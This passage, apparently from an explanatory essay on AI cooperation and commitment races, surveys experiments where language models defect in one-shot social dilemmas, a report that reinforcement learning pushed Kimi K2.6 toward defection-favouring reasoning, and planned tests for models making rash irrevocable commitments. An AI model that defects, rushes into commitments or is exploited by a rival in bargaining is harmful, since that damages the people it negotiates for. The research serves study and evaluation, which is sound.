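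Cooperating because of a prediction carries another risk. A commenter on related work pointed out that a language model may expect other models to reason as it does, cooperate for that reason, and then be exploited. The same commenter thought there was some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. Recent models tend to bring up superrationality in such games, which seems to help them cooperate at least with exact copies of themselves. An AI that extended the same trust to a merely similar rival would make the mistake that Oesterheld's condition on similarity was meant to rule out.

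### What experiments on language models have measured

Experiments with language models have mostly been about cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Earlier studies had reported that models with stronger reasoning abilities cooperate less in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in games played once, whether or not they reason before answering.

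Tewolde and colleagues then compared ways of getting the same models to cooperate in the same games. They studied repeated play, reputation, contracts, and mediators, which can act on behalf of the players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* explains that the study focuses on these mechanisms because people who design systems for many agents often can't control the agents' goals.

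A contract works by changing the payoffs. If both players in Dai's 2009 Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract that fines a defector 2, defecting brings 4 when the other player cooperates and −1 when the other defects. Cooperating brings 5 and 0 in the same cases, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

Such a study can show whether models make good use of the ability to bind themselves, the side of commitment that Dafoe and colleagues hoped to develop. It is much weaker evidence about races, because both players see the contract before it takes effect, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the obvious contract treats them equally. To recreate the race, the experimenters would have to let each model commit beforehand to signing only contracts that gave it, say, 60% of the gains.

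Other research bears on Dai's suggestion that agents with correlated decisions might hold back from a race together. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions a preprint on language models with the claim that "similarity signals can induce cooperation" in its title. If models also showed restraint towards rivals they believed were similar to themselves, a race between them would be less likely.

Training may work against this. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6, a language model, became more sympathetic to CDT, even in its answers to abstract questions, after researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on games against its twin. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward. With Dai's payoffs, an attempt that defects earns 1 more than an attempt that cooperates, whatever the twin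 did, so the training favors reasoning that follows CDT and ends in defection over reasoning that follows EDT and ends in cooperation.

This supports one of Kokotajlo's fears, that an AI might acquire an exploitable decision theory by accident because it was rewarded during training. But the experiment tested only one model and shows only which theory that model favours. It doesn't show that the model would try to bind itself early given the chance, or act on the theory when the stakes were high.

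The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to develop the tests that come closest to Kokotajlo's worry. DiGiovanni wants to test whether models recommend irrevocable commitments that would rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for one, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI where it would clearly help. He would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to others, and end with simulations such as a variant of the strategy game Diplomacy. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the first tests and what he would count as an unambiguous failure.

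He limits himself to unambiguous failures because a broader attempt to change how models bargain could do harm, such as by making them delay commitments that would have helped. He also expects that such failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and doesn't know how much one can learn about later models from today's.

One planned test checks whether models commit without gathering relevant information when they have enough time and the tools to do so. This would detect carelessness, but in a commitment race an agent stops gathering information because it expects to gain by stopping. A model could pass the test and still rush into a commitment when it believed a rival was about to make one.

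Clifton's 2020 proposal for an experiment on human players would work better with language models. Two models would divide a resource. Each would choose when to lock in a demand and would learn of the other's choice only after a delay. Researchers could lengthen the delay, or tell a model that its opponent usually gives way, and see whether it committed sooner. They could also test directly for the misjudgements that make a race dangerous by asking each model how likely its opponent was to commit and comparing the answer with what the opponent did.

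Few people are available to do this work. In the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that very limited capacity was holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). It announced a four-week online course for August, partly to find people it could hire.
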